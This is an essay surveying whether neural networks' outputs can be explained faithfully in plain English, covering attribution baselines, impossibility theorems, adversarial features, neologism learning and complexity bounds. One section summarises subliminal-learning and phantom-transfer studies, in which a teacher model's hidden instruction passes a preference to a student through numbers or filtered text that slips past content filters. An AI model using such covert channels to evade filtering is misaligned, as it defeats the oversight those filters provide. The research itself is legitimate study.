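*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) discusses the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. F equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Suppose x is a loan applicant's savings, measured in months of repayments, and she has two months' worth. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and her savings score 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of 1, the slope is 0 all the way, so they score 0. She could truthfully be told that her savings got her the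 loan, if the comparison is with having none, or that they made no difference, if the comparison is with having one month's worth.

Cui and Fan think an input of all zeros, which for a picture is a completely black image, is a reasonable baseline. But they also report that an object-detection network still produces boxes and class scores when given a black image, so black isn't neutral for the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological", because it confuses being important to the model with being different from zero. By the formula above, a black pixel always scores 0 against a black baseline, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour. On a loan form, zeros would describe an applicant with no income, no debts and an age of zero. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference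 point.

The choice of baseline can greatly affect how well integrated gradients scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested the method on 500 images using a measure called DiffID, where higher is better. It scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's new method scored 0.345 with the black baseline but 0.314 with the blurred one, only 0.010 above ordinary integrated gradients, so most of its apparent advantage came from the baseline.

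Tests like these can also depend on a baseline. A common one replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the output falls, so the tester must choose the replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, this choice determines which attribution method scores best. Integrated gradients is among the best possible methods if the tester replaces pixels with zeros, but other methods are best if the tester uses random noise.

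One response is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several versions of this, including one that draws baselines from the training data. Averaging makes the scores more stable, but someone still has to choose the set of examples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that this choice also matters for SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, because changing the background data changes the quantity SHAP estimates.

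It seems better to choose a baseline that fits the question. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approved her, the bank could use approved applicants as the baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) does this with microscope slides, comparing tissue that contains a tumour with tissue from tumour-free slides. It reports clearer heat maps as a result, though clarity is more a sign that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful.

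### A weight that changes sign

Attribution scores describe one particular model, and another model trained on data from the same people can give the opposite explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a formula for flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on which other inputs are included.

Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose there are 1,000 old people, of whom 800 are vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, of whom 200 are. Vaccination cuts the risk of flu from 20 to 18 per cent for the old and from 4 to 2 per cent for the young. Among the vaccinated, 144 old people and 4 young people catch flu, which is 14.8 per cent of the group. Among the unvaccinated, 40 old people and 32 young people catch it, which is 7.2 per cent. A linear model whose only input is vaccination therefore gives it a weight of +7.6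 percentage points. If we add age as a second input, the weight on vaccination becomes −2 percentage points.

"Your predicted risk is high partly because you are vaccinated" is a faithful explanation of the first model's output, but it would be terrible medical advice. A patient can't tell from the sentence that it describes a formula that doesn't include her age, and most people would take it as a claim about vaccines.

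Equally accurate models can have different explanations, so we can't use accuracy to decide which explanation to believe. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP explained different types of model differently even when they made the same predictions. When two features carry almost the same information, a bank can retrain its model and get one that is just as accurate but relies on the other feature. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the model does, so it can't also be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

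### What the scores cannot predict

For a large class of methods and models, the finding that an applicant's income counted against her does not imply that a higher income would help, although she will probably conclude that it would.

Suppose two models score applicants using only income. Both give 0.41 to an applicant who earns $30,000 and 0.60 to one who earns $45,000. If we take $45,000 as the baseline, the attribution to the first applicant's income is 0.41 − 0.60 = −0.19 in both models. The first model's output rises steadily between the two incomes, while the second model's output falls to 0.38 at $33,000 before it climbs. A $2,000 raise would therefore help her with the first model and hurt her with the second, even though the attribution is the same.

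*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP's version of Shapley values meet both conditions.

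The theorem concerns how the output behaves as one feature varies within a distance δ of the person's actual value while the others stay fixed. Take any two candidate behaviours, g₀ and g₁, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest chance, across all models in the class that follow g₀, that she answers g₀. Sensitivity is the lowest chance, across all those that follow g₁, that she answers g₁. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit.

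The result requires that some of the baseline lie outside the range the applicant is asking about, and that the class of possible models contain every model that follows g₀ or g₁ inside that range and consists of two joined linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition for simple behaviours such as rising and falling. The proof works because the scores depend on the output at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. Whatever the model does near her, another model in the class does the opposite there and differs far away by just enough to produce the same score.

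The theorem applies to two common questions. One is whether raising a feature would raise the output on average, which an applicant needs to know to improve her chances. The other is whether the output responds to a feature at all, which a hospital might ask about a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival results. The theorem implies that the scores alone can't support that conclusion.

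Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might not matter much for real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used attribution scores to answer both questions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better on images.

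Some questions about a model's behaviour can still be answered despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient (the slope of the output at the applicant's own values) reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. A bank that has built its model so that the output can only rise with income doesn't need the scores to know the direction. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see what happens to the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, provided the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in ten features moves the output by more than 1 per cent. The test would detect such a movement more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

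The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are false. Income still accounts for −0.19 of the difference between the applicant and the baseline, but it is a mistake to treat that figure as a prediction about the effect of a small raise.

### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 per cent said they ran into disagreements between explanations in their daily work. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), they also found that integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works by sampling) and LIME often gave contradictory explanations on four real datasets. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results.

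*XALIGN* (2026) found the same conflicts when comparing LIME with two versions of SHAP on several prediction tasks, including German credit data. The methods sometimes disagreed even about whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements to how methods treat correlated features, as in the renting example, and features that act together. Suppose a model refuses a loan only when an applicant has both late payments and heavy debts. Removing either one reverses the refusal, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives each full credit for the refusal, while Shapley values give each half.

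*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped people's ages into bands and measured how the explanations changed. When banding changed the prediction more, SHAP's score for age usually changed more, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME the correlation was only about 0.10. The reason may be that LIME measures a local slope, which stays the same when the output rises by the same amount everywhere. But when the researchers repeated the calculation on the same person, LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, and they couldn't rule out that this noise was hiding a real effect. Some disagreement between methods is therefore probably sampling error.

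The rest seems to arise because the methods compute different things. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows that a single prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its inputs. Some methods calculate each feature's share of the output, while others find a smallest set of features that is enough to produce it, and descriptions of the methods often don't specify which. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, reached a similar conclusion. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that behave chaotically, and used the equations to derive the correct explanations for each family of methods, which differed between families. The network's explanations could also depart furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best, so an accurate forecast did not guarantee that the network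 had learned the real relationships.

### Stating the comparison

The best reply to these objections is that an attribution needs a baseline just as a speed needs a reference point. Cui and Fan use this comparison to show that a score without a baseline is meaningless, but it also works as a defence, because a car's speed is real even though it is relative to the road. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats dependence on the baseline as mathematically necessary, because the scores divide up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends publishing the baseline with every attribution. In its tests on physical simulations, changing the baseline made no meaningful difference to measured faithfulness, which is what we would expect if different baselines give accurate answers to different questions.

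This reply is convincing, and in simple cases the result is still plain English. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant: "You reported an income of $30,000. If you had reported $45,000, the average for people we approve, and everything else had been the same, we would have approved you." The letter states the contrast (approval), the baseline ($45,000) and the question (the effect of changing one entry on the form). The bank can check it by running the model once more. The applicant in the loan example from Biradar and colleagues could get an even shorter letter: "We would have approved you if your balance had been over $3,000."

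Shapley values are harder to put into words. An accurate version might read: "Averaged over every order in which we could replace the typical applicant's details with yours, your income lowered your score by 0.12." The words are ordinary, but few applicants would know how to use the sentence, and any who concluded that a pay rise would improve their score would be making the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues ruled out. Shortening it to "because your income is low" makes it easier to read but omits the averaging and the comparison with a typical applicant that made the original true.

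The applicant can't tell from the letter about $45,000 what would happen at $35,000. If she also had three late payments, and the model would have approved her without them, a letter about the payments would be just as accurate. Attribution scores can help the bank decide which fact to mention first, but the ranking may change with the baseline, so the bank should choose the baseline before seeing the scores.

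## Whether ordinary words can name what a network responds to

The inputs on a loan form have names, so a bank can explain a decision by writing "your income is low". A photograph, however, reaches a network as thousands of brightness values, and the network may respond to patterns among them that have no name in any language.

This suggests a general argument against plain-English explanations. An explanation has to name whatever made the difference to the output, but networks respond to properties that English has no names for. When one of these properties made the difference, no plain-English explanation exists. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) defend a similar view in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that because people and machines divide the world into different concepts, researchers will have to coin new words.

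The first premise is too strong, because a phrase can often replace a name. English has no single word for having late payments and heavy debts at once, but the bank can still tell an applicant that the combination was the problem. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length. They object that long descriptions make conversation unworkable, as if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one.

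"No name" can also mean several things. People may have no word yet for a property they could easily learn to recognise, and somebody can invent one. They may be able to define the property only at length, say with a table of figures, so that an explanation can be true but not short. Or it may be that no person could learn to recognise the property. The argument depends on cases of this last kind, and the best candidates come from research on images.

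### Patterns that people cannot see

A change too small for anyone to notice in a photograph can make a network classify a dog as a cat. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and many used to regard such errors as flukes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes work because they alter patterns that really help to tell dogs from cats.

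They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and shift f so that its average is zero. Then f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y, and robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change δ that an adversary could make:

useful: average of y × f(x) > 0

robust: average of [lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all permitted δ] > 0

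A measure of how furry an animal looks is probably both useful and robust. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class in ordinary photographs, but an invisible change to the photograph can reverse the prediction.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered every training image slightly so that an ordinary network would put it in a different class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. If the training images had contained nothing useful except what people can see, the network should have done no better than guessing (10 per cent). When the new labels were chosen at random, it got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per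 cent for a network trained on the original set.

A second version of the experiment, in which all images from one class received the same wrong label, is more convincing. Every dog, for example, might be labelled a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and do very badly on the test, but the trained network still got 43.7 per cent right. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the first version scored 87.9 per cent and the second 64.4, against 96.6 for normal training. The new networks must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for real photographs.

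Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Later work has questioned how useful the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that they aren't real features. Some adversarial examples don't involve such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights, so in these cases the photograph contains no meaningful property to name.

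Even when a network does respond to features people can't see, a short, true sentence in ordinary words can describe them: "The network called this dog a cat because of a faint pattern in the pixels, invisible to people, that is common in photographs of cats." So the conclusion of the vocabulary argument is, strictly speaking, false even in its best case. But the sentence identifies the pattern only by what it does, so a reader can't look for the pattern in the next photograph, and the same sentence would fit thousands of other errors.

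The people who train a network can partly control how much it relies on these invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network that resists tampering. Ordinary training on that set produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to tampering.

### Five per cent of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked most of the pixels in each image and left the rest unchanged. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until 5 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image was left. One network, trained on whole images, classified these remnants correctly 92.5 per cent of the time, the same as for whole images. When the researchers kept a random 5 per cent instead, the network did no better than guessing. Four people correctly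 classified an average of 19.2 per cent of a sample of the selected remnants, whereas people classify about 94 per cent of whole images correctly.

New networks trained only on the remnants also reached about 92 per cent accuracy, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns. That may overstate the case, because a trained network guided the choice of pixels, and the choice itself could carry information about the class. The researchers tried to limit this by selecting pixels for the class the network predicted rather than the true class, but the two usually coincide when a network is right more than nine times in ten. Other networks trained on whole images also performed poorly on remnants chosen with the first network. One of the same design classified only 25.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent for the first.

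Several of their ImageNet results are easy to put into words, although the results are often cited as further evidence of alien perception. For a picture labelled "pizza", the pixels that were enough for a confident answer lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky. We can say in plain English that the network classified the picture as a giant panda partly because of the bamboo, even though that is a poor reason for the answer.

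Both experiments used image classifiers that were standard around 2020. They show what training on photographs can produce, but not how much the chat models of 2026, many of which accept images, rely on similar patterns. The evidence on language models is more recent.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the design described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers give a "teacher" model a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. Then they train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining replies. When they ask the student for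 its favourite animal, its answer is often "owl".

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when training could adjust all its weights, and 87 per cent of the time when training could adjust only a very small add-on to the weights. The effect can also depend on the hidden instructions at the start of the context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a line in each prompt identifying the student as ChatGPT. In testing, 97.9 per cent of its replies mentioned wolves when the same line was present, and 0.9 per cent did when the line was replaced with one identifying it as Qwen.

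Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must start from the same base model. Later tests showed this to be a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students met this standard, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19 per cent met it, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

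Nobody who reads a list like "654, 823, 571" could guess that its writer was fond of owls. The property of such text that affects a model has no name, but people may be able to define it. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in one family of models, and 5 to 36 per cent in another. For the first family, then, much of the property is a frequency table, which people could understand, though it would be tedious to read out.

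The process that transmits the preference may be easier to describe than the numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction. The shift also affects which numbers the teacher writes, and training on those numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. Adding that shift to an untrained copy made it favour cats, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half the effect. Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms, and the question isn't settled. But if Blank and colleagues are right, a few sentences of ordinary words can explain the process, even though nobody can name what is special about "654, 823, 571".

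The training question has an even shorter answer: "It says owl because we trained it on numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls." An engineer can test this by training another student on numbers from a teacher that was not given the instruction. The word "owl" may still be too precise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits in each of three categories (cities, animals and colours) and found that students also came to favour traits similar to the teacher's, and that these preferences often grew more than the preference for the teacher's own trait.

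A related experiment shows why it's risky to conclude that words can't describe a property. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing number sequences, and filters remove every answer that refers to the thing it favours, such as the United Kingdom. The student still picks up the preference, even when it and the teacher are different models. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the filtered answers still contained subtle traces of the preference that readers could often identify. Ordinary words could therefore describe the property, even though the filters had missed it.

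All these experiments used models older or much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. They show that language models can detect properties that readers overlook, but not how often such a property determines an ordinary reply, like the one about fixed-rate mortgages.

### Inventing words for a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want researchers to coin words for such properties as they find them, partly because existing words mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as sentiment with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They also think a good word has to be specific enough to be informative, unlike "thing", and general enough to reuse, unlike a word for the exact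 arrangement of chairs around one table.

They propose a way of adding words to a language model, which they call neologism learning. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new token w with a new embedding E and freeze everything else in the model. They put the word into prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a w answer." Each prompt x comes with a response y⁺ that has the quality they want and a response y⁻ that doesn't. Training then adjusts only E:

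choose E to minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss L is low when the model gives the chosen response y⁺ a high probability and the rejected response y⁻ a relatively low one. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If nobody uses the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. The team, which included all three proponents, trained new words for seven qualities, including brevity, flattery and wrong answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words and the examples of short answers averaged 90, so an average of 90 words would score 100 per cent. The new word for brevity scored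 105 per cent, which works out at about 55 words. The average score over the seven new words was 92 per cent.

The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant, although it had never seen definitions of them. Another model, Gemini, condensed Gemma's answers to a questionnaire into a description. To check the description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured the change in behaviour again. The descriptions scored 83 per cent on average, so a longer passage of ordinary English reproduced most of the new word's effect. Single synonyms scored much lower, averaging 25 per cent for the first one Gemma offered and 39 per cent for the best.

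These scores measure whether a description works on a model, and a description can work without being accurate. The description of the "wrong answer" word was an instruction to produce random words, broken sentences and misspellings, which is closer to gibberish than to wrong answers, yet it scored 127 per cent. The synonyms can be misleading too. Gemma suggested "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for a word that made it use "like" more often. Training had started from the embedding of "single", so Gemma was probably describing the starting point instead of what the word had come to mean.

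One synonym that Gemma suggested for a word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack", which worked for no reason that a person could see. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. Such synonyms are a problem for plain-English explanations even when no word is missing, because an explanation may use an ordinary word that affects models in a way its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest.

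Later studies have extended the method. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that new words controlled a model better than retraining it with small add-ons on the same data. They also report that the model sometimes made up words of its own when asked what a new word meant. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the numbers a model uses to produce a word as well as those it uses to read one, and uses a wider range of questions.

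These results are useful for controlling models, but they are weak evidence about concepts that people lack. Brevity, flattery and error already had English names. The nearest thing to a machine's own concept in the tests was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. It worked 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers showed Gemma five examples instead. But people didn't learn what makes Gemini assign an answer a high probability. A user told "It wrote this because the answer is w" would still need to learn what w covers.

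### Chess concepts without definitions

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal workings that appeared to go beyond what human players know. They then used positions typical of each concept to teach four top grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. All four got better at solving such positions.

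The study shows that a concept can be new to the best chess players in the world and still be learnable. If so, these concepts don't have names yet. Players could name them as they named "fork" and "pin", which are patterns that beginners learn from examples.

This seems to be a kind of explanation that relies mostly on examples instead of words. Suppose AlphaZero makes a strange knight move, and a coach tells a student, "It played that for the same reason as in these four positions." The sentence is short, uses ordinary words, and is true if the same internal concept influenced all five moves. But it is incomplete without the positions, which contain most of the explanation. It also needs an audience that can learn from the examples. A grandmaster has spent decades learning to see what matters on a board, but a refused loan applicant can't be expected to study sample applications until she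 develops a feel for them.

Better puzzle scores also don't prove that the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concept. They might have found the same moves another way, just as the gibberish description produced wrong answers from Gemma. Results from four exceptional players don't show how well this kind of teaching would work for anyone else.

### Whether networks and people find the same concepts

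Some researchers doubt that capable networks will have many concepts that are foreign to people. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the structure of the world makes certain concepts more useful than others. Someone across the street from a tree can't be affected by the position of each molecule in it, but may well be affected by its height or by whether it is falling. A few such summaries contain nearly everything that matters at a distance. Any system that learns to predict the world efficiently should therefore find roughly the same summaries, and people have already named many of them. If this is right, examples like the invisible cat pattern should be exceptions.

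The closest experimental work compares networks with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the hypothesis predicts this even for models that differ in design, training data, or whether they handle text or images.

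Researchers can test this by giving two networks the same photographs. For each photograph, they list the ten others whose activations in the first network are most similar to its own, then do the same for the second network. If four photographs appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.4. Other measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the photographs at once.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that such scores tend to rise with network size even without any real agreement. They corrected for this by estimating the scores that randomly matched photographs would produce. After the correction, most of the convergence on the global measures disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. For example, two networks might both place a panda closer to a bear than to a bus, but differ in how much closer.

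The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the global convergence may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match among many layers, so they consider the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similar scores may partly reflect chance correlations rather than networks representing the same things.

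The agreement about neighbours is encouraging for plain English, because a word like "panda" can pick out a group of similar things even if nobody can say exactly how similar they are. But networks can also converge on patterns that people don't perceive. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on photographs whose only useful patterns were invisible to people. The kinds that learned most from those patterns were also the easiest to fool with altered photographs made for a different network, which suggests that they had all learned similar patterns. Showing that networks converge on concepts people have therefore requires comparing them with people, not just with each other. Carter and colleagues made such a comparison, and their four volunteers recognised fewer than one in five of the images that the networks classified easily.

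## Whether a true explanation can be short

Even if English had a word for every pattern a network responds to, a true explanation might be too long for anyone to read. Its length depends on whether it must cover one output or everything the network does, and on how much it may leave out.

### Counting descriptions

Suppose a bank's form has ten yes-or-no questions, and a network turns the answers into "approve" or "refuse". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in the form. A complete description of the network's behaviour must give the decision for each one, which takes 1,024 yes-or-no facts, or bits. There are therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions from forms to decisions.

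Each word drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 carries at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so giving every function its own text takes about 1,024 / 13.3 ≈ 77 words. Even if every string of words counted as a description, texts of 76 words or fewer could cover only about one function in 18,000. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves the same point for computer programs: there are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so at most that many functions have a description that short.

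Seventy-seven words make a short paragraph, but the number of words needed doubles with every extra question. With 30 questions there are about 1.07 billion possible forms, and almost every function needs about 81 million words. At 238 words per minute, the reading speed for English nonfiction that Suzuki and Wang cite, reading that many words would take almost eight months, day and night.

This limit applies to global explanations, which cover every form. A local explanation of one refusal needs to convey much less. If it only has to identify which of the ten answers were responsible, there are 1,024 possible lists. Specifying one takes ten bits, which is less than a single word carries.

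### How far a network can be compressed

The counting argument is about typical functions, and most functions have no pattern. A trained network is unlikely to compute one of these. If it predicts repayment well for new applicants, it must have picked up some regularity, since a function without a pattern would be no use beyond the training data. Some patterns can be stated briefly. The rule "refuse anyone who answers yes to three or more questions" takes ten words, and it settles the decision on all 1,024 forms, or on all 1.07 billion if there are 30 questions.

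The network is also a description of itself. One with 30 inputs and 1,000 weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16,000 bits, or about 1,200 words instead of 81 million. It may be possible to shrink the network further. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone.

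Chat models would have to shrink enormously before a person could read and remember one. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion weights, very small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at only 4 bits per weight. A person who read without stopping would get through about 4 billion bits a year. The world record for reciting pi from memory is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

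These figures describe the weights as engineers store them, and a much shorter description might exist. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest one. Suzuki and Wang suspect that no short program could match today's chat models, because no program wrote good text until large language models arrived. They call this a hypothesis that calculation can't confirm. Their guess seems reasonable, although people's failure to find a short program is only weak evidence that none exists.

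### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang published a theorem about the task the model has to perform, rather than the typical function. It uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces the output y from the input x. If x is a page of text and y is the same page in capitals, C(y | x) is small, because a few instructions convert x into y. If y is a thousand random digits unrelated to x, the program has to contain the digits, so C(y | x) is about the length of y.

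The theorem states that:

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) − k

Q(y | x) is the model's probability for y. The explanation e is completely faithful to the model's probabilities for the input x, and |e| is its length in characters. L is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. The constant k is the same for every model, input and output. The first term, the surprise, is 0 when Q(y | x) is 1 and rises by 1 each time the probability halves. Correct outputs have low surprise on average if the model performs well.

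The proof turns the explanation into a program for y. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can assign short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones, so that the code for y takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed program that reads them together produce y from x, so their total length is at least C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that does this. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and k includes the length of the fixed program.

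Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model gives it a surprise of 1,000 bits. If we ignore k, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 1,280 characters, or more than 200 words.

It follows that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The task is complex, so correct outputs have a high complexity given their inputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can understand the explanation, which requires it at least to be short.
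- The explanation is completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang think developers should usually give up the last condition, since they can't simplify the task and won't accept a bad model or an unreadable explanation. Suzuki and Wang make an exception when a simpler model that performs worse would be good enough.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem sets no useful minimum length for an explanation of a single loan refusal. The output is either "approve" or "refuse", and a program that prints "refuse" is tiny whatever the applicant wrote on her form, so C(y | x) is never more than a small constant.

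More generally, C(y | x) can't be much larger than the length of y, because a program can always contain y and print it. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than fifty words for a fifty-word chat reply. It requires long explanations only for long outputs, such as documents or pictures, and only to the extent that the information in them comes from neither the input nor chance.

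Suzuki and Wang describe an extreme case in which the only correct output is a long string with no pattern. For example, a chat model might memorise a 1,000-digit number and recite it perfectly. A completely faithful explanation would leave zero surprise about the output, so it has to contain all the digits. "It memorised the number from a web page in its training data" would be short and possibly true, but no one could recover the digits from it.

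By their definition, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed procedure can calculate the model's output probabilities from it to any precision. Such an explanation need not give reasons. If a model can reply only "fixed" or "variable", then "It gives 'fixed' a probability of 0.6 and 'variable' 0.4" is completely faithful, though it gives no reason for either number. "It favours 'fixed' because the company gave it a hidden instruction to do so" gives a reason, but it isn't completely faithful because the probabilities can't be calculated from it. Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem also covers explanations of the mechanism if researchers attach the network's internal numbers to the output. Even for a loan refusal, an explanation that let an engineer recover every activation might have to be very long, but the applicant didn't ask for that much detail.

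The constant k also depends on what the reader already knows. It has to cover the length of a description of the procedure that turns explanations into probabilities. If the reader has the network, that procedure can include it, and the completely faithful explanation is then "Run the network." The inequality still holds, but only because k has grown to billions of bits. Most people don't have the weights, but their background knowledge also shortens explanations. Sarkar gives the example of an employee who explains that he was late because his bus was cancelled and he had to walk. He doesn't need to add that walking is slower than taking the bus.

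Counting more things as inputs lowers the complexity as well. Suppose a chat model's reply repeats a long paragraph from a leaflet that the software looked up. The reply may have a high complexity if only the user's question counts as input, but it has a low one if the leaflet counts too, because "copy the second paragraph of the leaflet" is then enough to produce it. What counts as input therefore affects how long a completely faithful explanation has to be.

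Suzuki and Wang acknowledge two limitations. Their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it sets no limit for nearly faithful ones. It also measures the length of an explanation but not the time needed to work out the probabilities from it. This makes the theorem too lenient, because a one-page explanation doesn't help a reader who would need centuries of calculation to apply it.

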